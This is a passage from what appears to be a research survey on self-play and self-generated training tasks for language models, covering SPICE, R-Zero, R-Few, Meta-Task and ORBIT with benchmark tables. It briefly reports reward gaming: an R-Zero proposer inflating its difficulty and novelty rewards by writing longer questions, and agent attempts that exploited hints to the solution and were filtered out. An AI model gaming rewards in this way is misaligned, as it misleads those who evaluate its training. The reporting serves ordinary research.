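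*SAGE* rewards its proposer only if the proposer solves its own problem and an opponent fails. The programming version verifies problems by running the code. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. A judge can catch errors that a vote misses, but only if it is more reliable than the solver on questions the solver finds hard.

### Questions taken from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method from Meta, takes the answers from existing text. One model again plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As solver, it must answer without seeing the document, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks even though they share the same weights.

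One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses, in which the solver had to find the distance to the planet's star by comparing the apparent sizes of the moon and star. This is a much better question, although the solver might give the answer, 149.6 million kilometres, without calculating it, because it is also the Earth's distance from the Sun.

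Liu and colleagues base the proposer's reward on p(1 − p), the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues use to select levels. The table compares it with the other two rewards:

| Solver's right answers out of 8 | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero*, before the repetition penalty | *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
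| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For *R-Zero*, "right" means that an answer agrees with the most common one, so at least one answer always counts.

*SPICE* compared three rewards while keeping the documents and everything else the same. The average score was 40.7 with the reward from *Absolute Zero*, 43.6 with the one from *R-Zero*, and 44.9 with the new reward from *SPICE*. This supports the idea that a learner gains the most from tasks it solves about half the time, at least for a model with 4 billion weights.

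Liu and colleagues also ran the published code of the other two methods on four base models and tested the resulting models on eleven maths and general reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the average scores. In another control, a fixed and much larger model wrote the questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
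| *R-Zero* | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Larger model writes the questions | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| *SPICE* | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

*SPICE* did best with all four models. A proposer that adapted to the solver beat a larger one that didn't, but the larger one also lacked documents. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, training reached 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them, so about 60% of the improvement over the base model came without them.

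Performance improved for longer in *SPICE* than in *R-Zero*, rising steadily over 640 training steps. To check that both roles kept improving, Liu and colleagues compared versions from step 200 onwards. The solver from step 200 answered 55% of the questions from that step's proposer but only 35% of those from the final proposer. The final solver answered 85% of the questions from the step 200 proposer.

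These gains are hard to compare across papers. On the same seven maths benchmarks, *R-Zero* raises Qwen3-4B from 42.6 to 49.9 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but from 40.3 to 45.0 in Liu and colleagues'. On one of these benchmarks, a set of school word problems called GSM8K, the untrained model scores 88 in one paper and 73 in the other, while the trained models all score around 90. The apparent gain is therefore either 4 points or about 18, depending on how the researchers tested a base model that hasn't learned to answer questions in a fixed format.

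### Questions that get longer instead of better

Clune worried that a generator might find unexpected ways to maximise its reward, and a proposer can do this too. Huang and colleagues penalise repetition by grouping the questions in a batch by shared wording, so if 32 of 128 questions are near-copies, each loses 0.25 points. Removing this penalty lowered the maths score from 49.1 to 45.8, so the penalty helps, but it only measures wording within one batch.

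*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines the questions that *R-Zero* writes over a longer run. Their variety, measured by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again only because the questions became much longer. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length rather than deeper reasoning. A proposer can therefore earn both its difficulty and novelty rewards by writing longer questions.

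Their remedy, R-Few, uses a small set of human examples. Before each question, the proposer sees between zero and five of them, drawn from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 problems. The solver trains on questions of middling difficulty from both the proposer and the human set. The variety and length of the questions stayed stable, and the scores improved:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
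| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero* | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| *SPICE* (scores from Liu and colleagues) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human problems | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, the larger model did slightly better when trained on 5% of the human problems plus self-made ones than on all of the human problems, but the smaller model still did clearly better on the full human set. R-Few therefore does use human tasks, though about 2,300 examples were enough for most of the benefit. Examples from one subject mostly improved results in that subject, although maths examples also helped in other subjects.

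### What a proposer can't ask about

A proposer with no outside input can only write questions about things it has already learned. The project post for *SPICE* argues that no sampling method can change this, since the model's knowledge is a compressed copy of its original training data. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about why questions converge on familiar topics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists document-based methods as the main response to this problem.

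This limit applies to the topics of the questions more than to their answers. A model can write a program without knowing what it will print, then learn the output by running it. But running Python gives *Absolute Zero* new facts only about programs, not about history or medicine. Documents cover far more subjects, but the results depend on which documents are used. *SPICE* averaged 53.4 on maths and 29.8 on general reasoning with only mathematical documents, and 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. Someone still has to choose the collection, which acts as the prior from the earlier section on varied and realistic tasks.

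Several methods from 2026 give the proposer more material to draw on. *WIST* searches the open web by following a tree of topics that it expands during training, and typically does better than both closed self-play and training on a fixed document collection. *Dr. Zero* trains search agents on questions that require different numbers of search steps. *Agent0* lets the solver use tools, on the grounds that earlier methods stay within the model's inherent abilities.

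Open-ended work, such as writing an essay, has no answer to extract from a document. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes SCOPE, a method in which a frozen copy of the base model writes marking criteria for each question and grades the solver's responses. Freezing the copy prevents it from drifting during training, but it can't identify answers that are better than its criteria allow. Huang and colleagues say that extending their approach to subjective tasks remains a significant hurdle.

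### Practice tasks for agents

Agents that operate computers need tasks with working files and tests as well as questions. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write such tasks. The target benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gives an agent a command line in an isolated environment, an instruction, and tests that check the result. The task-writing agent works in the same kind of environment and produces a new instruction, environment, solution and set of tests. It must run its solution against its tests before it can finish.

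For variety, the researchers combined 39 technical areas, 10 writing styles and 4 difficulty levels, which gives 1,560 combinations. A second mode lets an agent design new categories from about 2,000 topics and 120 style descriptions. Agents can also download real code and data.

They produced about 15,000 tasks. A teacher model then made 14,040 attempts, of which 5,004 passed the tests. Another check removed attempts that were trivially short or had found hints to the solution, leaving 3,221. Training on recordings of these attempts gave the following success rates, averaged over three runs:

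| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% | 31.8% |

A rival method trained a model the same size as Qwen3-32B on 490,500 recordings and reached 27.4%, so checking each task in a real environment and filtering strictly seems to help. Pan and colleagues also searched for overlap with the benchmark's tasks and found no close matches.

But Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model that scores 52.5% on the benchmark, wrote the tasks, solved them and acted as judge, so the smaller models were imitating it rather than setting their own tasks. The result shows that generated tasks can pass on a strong model's abilities with few resources, but not that Qwen3-32B could have reached 31.8% on tasks of its own. *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments* attempts something closer to self-set training, with one model that learns both to write working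 environments and to solve them. It rewards the model for writing environments at the limit of what it can currently solve.

Another use of self-made tasks is preparation for a particular setting. Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Without a Syllabus*, gave agents time to explore an environment before they knew what its tasks would be. The agents could write notes, indexes or scripts, which another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then used to do the real tasks. Its weights never changed. The researchers compared three main ways of studying:

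- *Practice.* One model invents tasks for the environment, Haiku attempts them, and the system collects the lessons in a playbook.
- *Document processing.* A fixed program summarises the files and sorts them into a hierarchy of topics.
- *Free choice.* A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, decides how to study, with scripts for the other two methods available.

The table gives the average score on the real tasks as a percentage of the maximum:

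| Environment | No study | Practice | Document processing | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in 100,195 documents | 19.7 | 28.5 | 47.1 | 28.6 |
| Office documents | 54.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Law firm's files | 26.0 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 36.6 |
| Data analysis | 35.3 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 52.9 |
| Banking, law and consulting | 18.3 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 23.3 |
| Everyday apps | 57.6 | 64.5 | 60.3 | 66.5 |

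Practising on invented tasks helped in all six environments. The first PowerPlay experiments left open whether self-made tasks help with outside ones, and this result bears on that question, though Opus rather than Haiku invented the tasks here. Free choice did at least as well as practice in every environment, but its lead was negligible in three. On office documents and everyday apps, free choice did even better without the scripts than with them.

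When Samuel and colleagues raised the study budget, scores on the real tasks did not consistently rise. Studying did reduce the number of attempts Haiku needed to reach a given score, so it can be worthwhile for an agent that will do many tasks in one environment.

### Getting better at tasks and getting better at learning

*Absolute Zero*, *R-Zero* and *SPICE* measure how well a model answers benchmark questions after training. Their solvers get no feedback on a test question and no chance to try it again. In meta-learning terms, the results show generalisation to new questions, sometimes across subjects, but don't show that the models learn any faster.

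Huang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained one model on human-labelled maths problems and another on the same problems after *R-Zero* training. The second model finished 2.35 points higher, but it also started from a higher score, so the final difference doesn't show that it learned more from the labelled problems.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models specifically to learn from experience. Its method, ORBIT, applies Duan and colleagues' maze set-up to text games. The model plays the same game, with the same hidden rules or layout, three times in a row and can read the full record of its earlier attempts. Its training reward is the number of those three games it wins.

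The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a fixed tendency, with 512 versions of each. The test games, which the model had not trained on, were a partly visible maze and Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. After training, Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, averaged over the two test games. It also did far better than the same kind of model after ordinary reinforcement learning, and larger models gained more.

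A model's total wins don't by themselves show that it has learned. A model that wins 20%, 50% and 80% of its first, second and third attempts earns the same average reward as one that wins 50% every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also reported results for each attempt, and found that ORBIT raised the success rate on the third attempt in both test games.

This is better evidence of learning to learn than any of the self-set tasks provide, but people wrote all seven games. Lin and colleagues say the test games differ substantially from the training games, but Mastermind has a lot in common with Wordle, since in both a player uses feedback to narrow down a hidden sequence. The maze is a more demanding test. ORBIT also allows only three attempts, because the record of longer play would not fit in the 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) that its models can read at once. Lin and colleagues did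 not try generated games, which could supply far more than five kinds of hidden rule.
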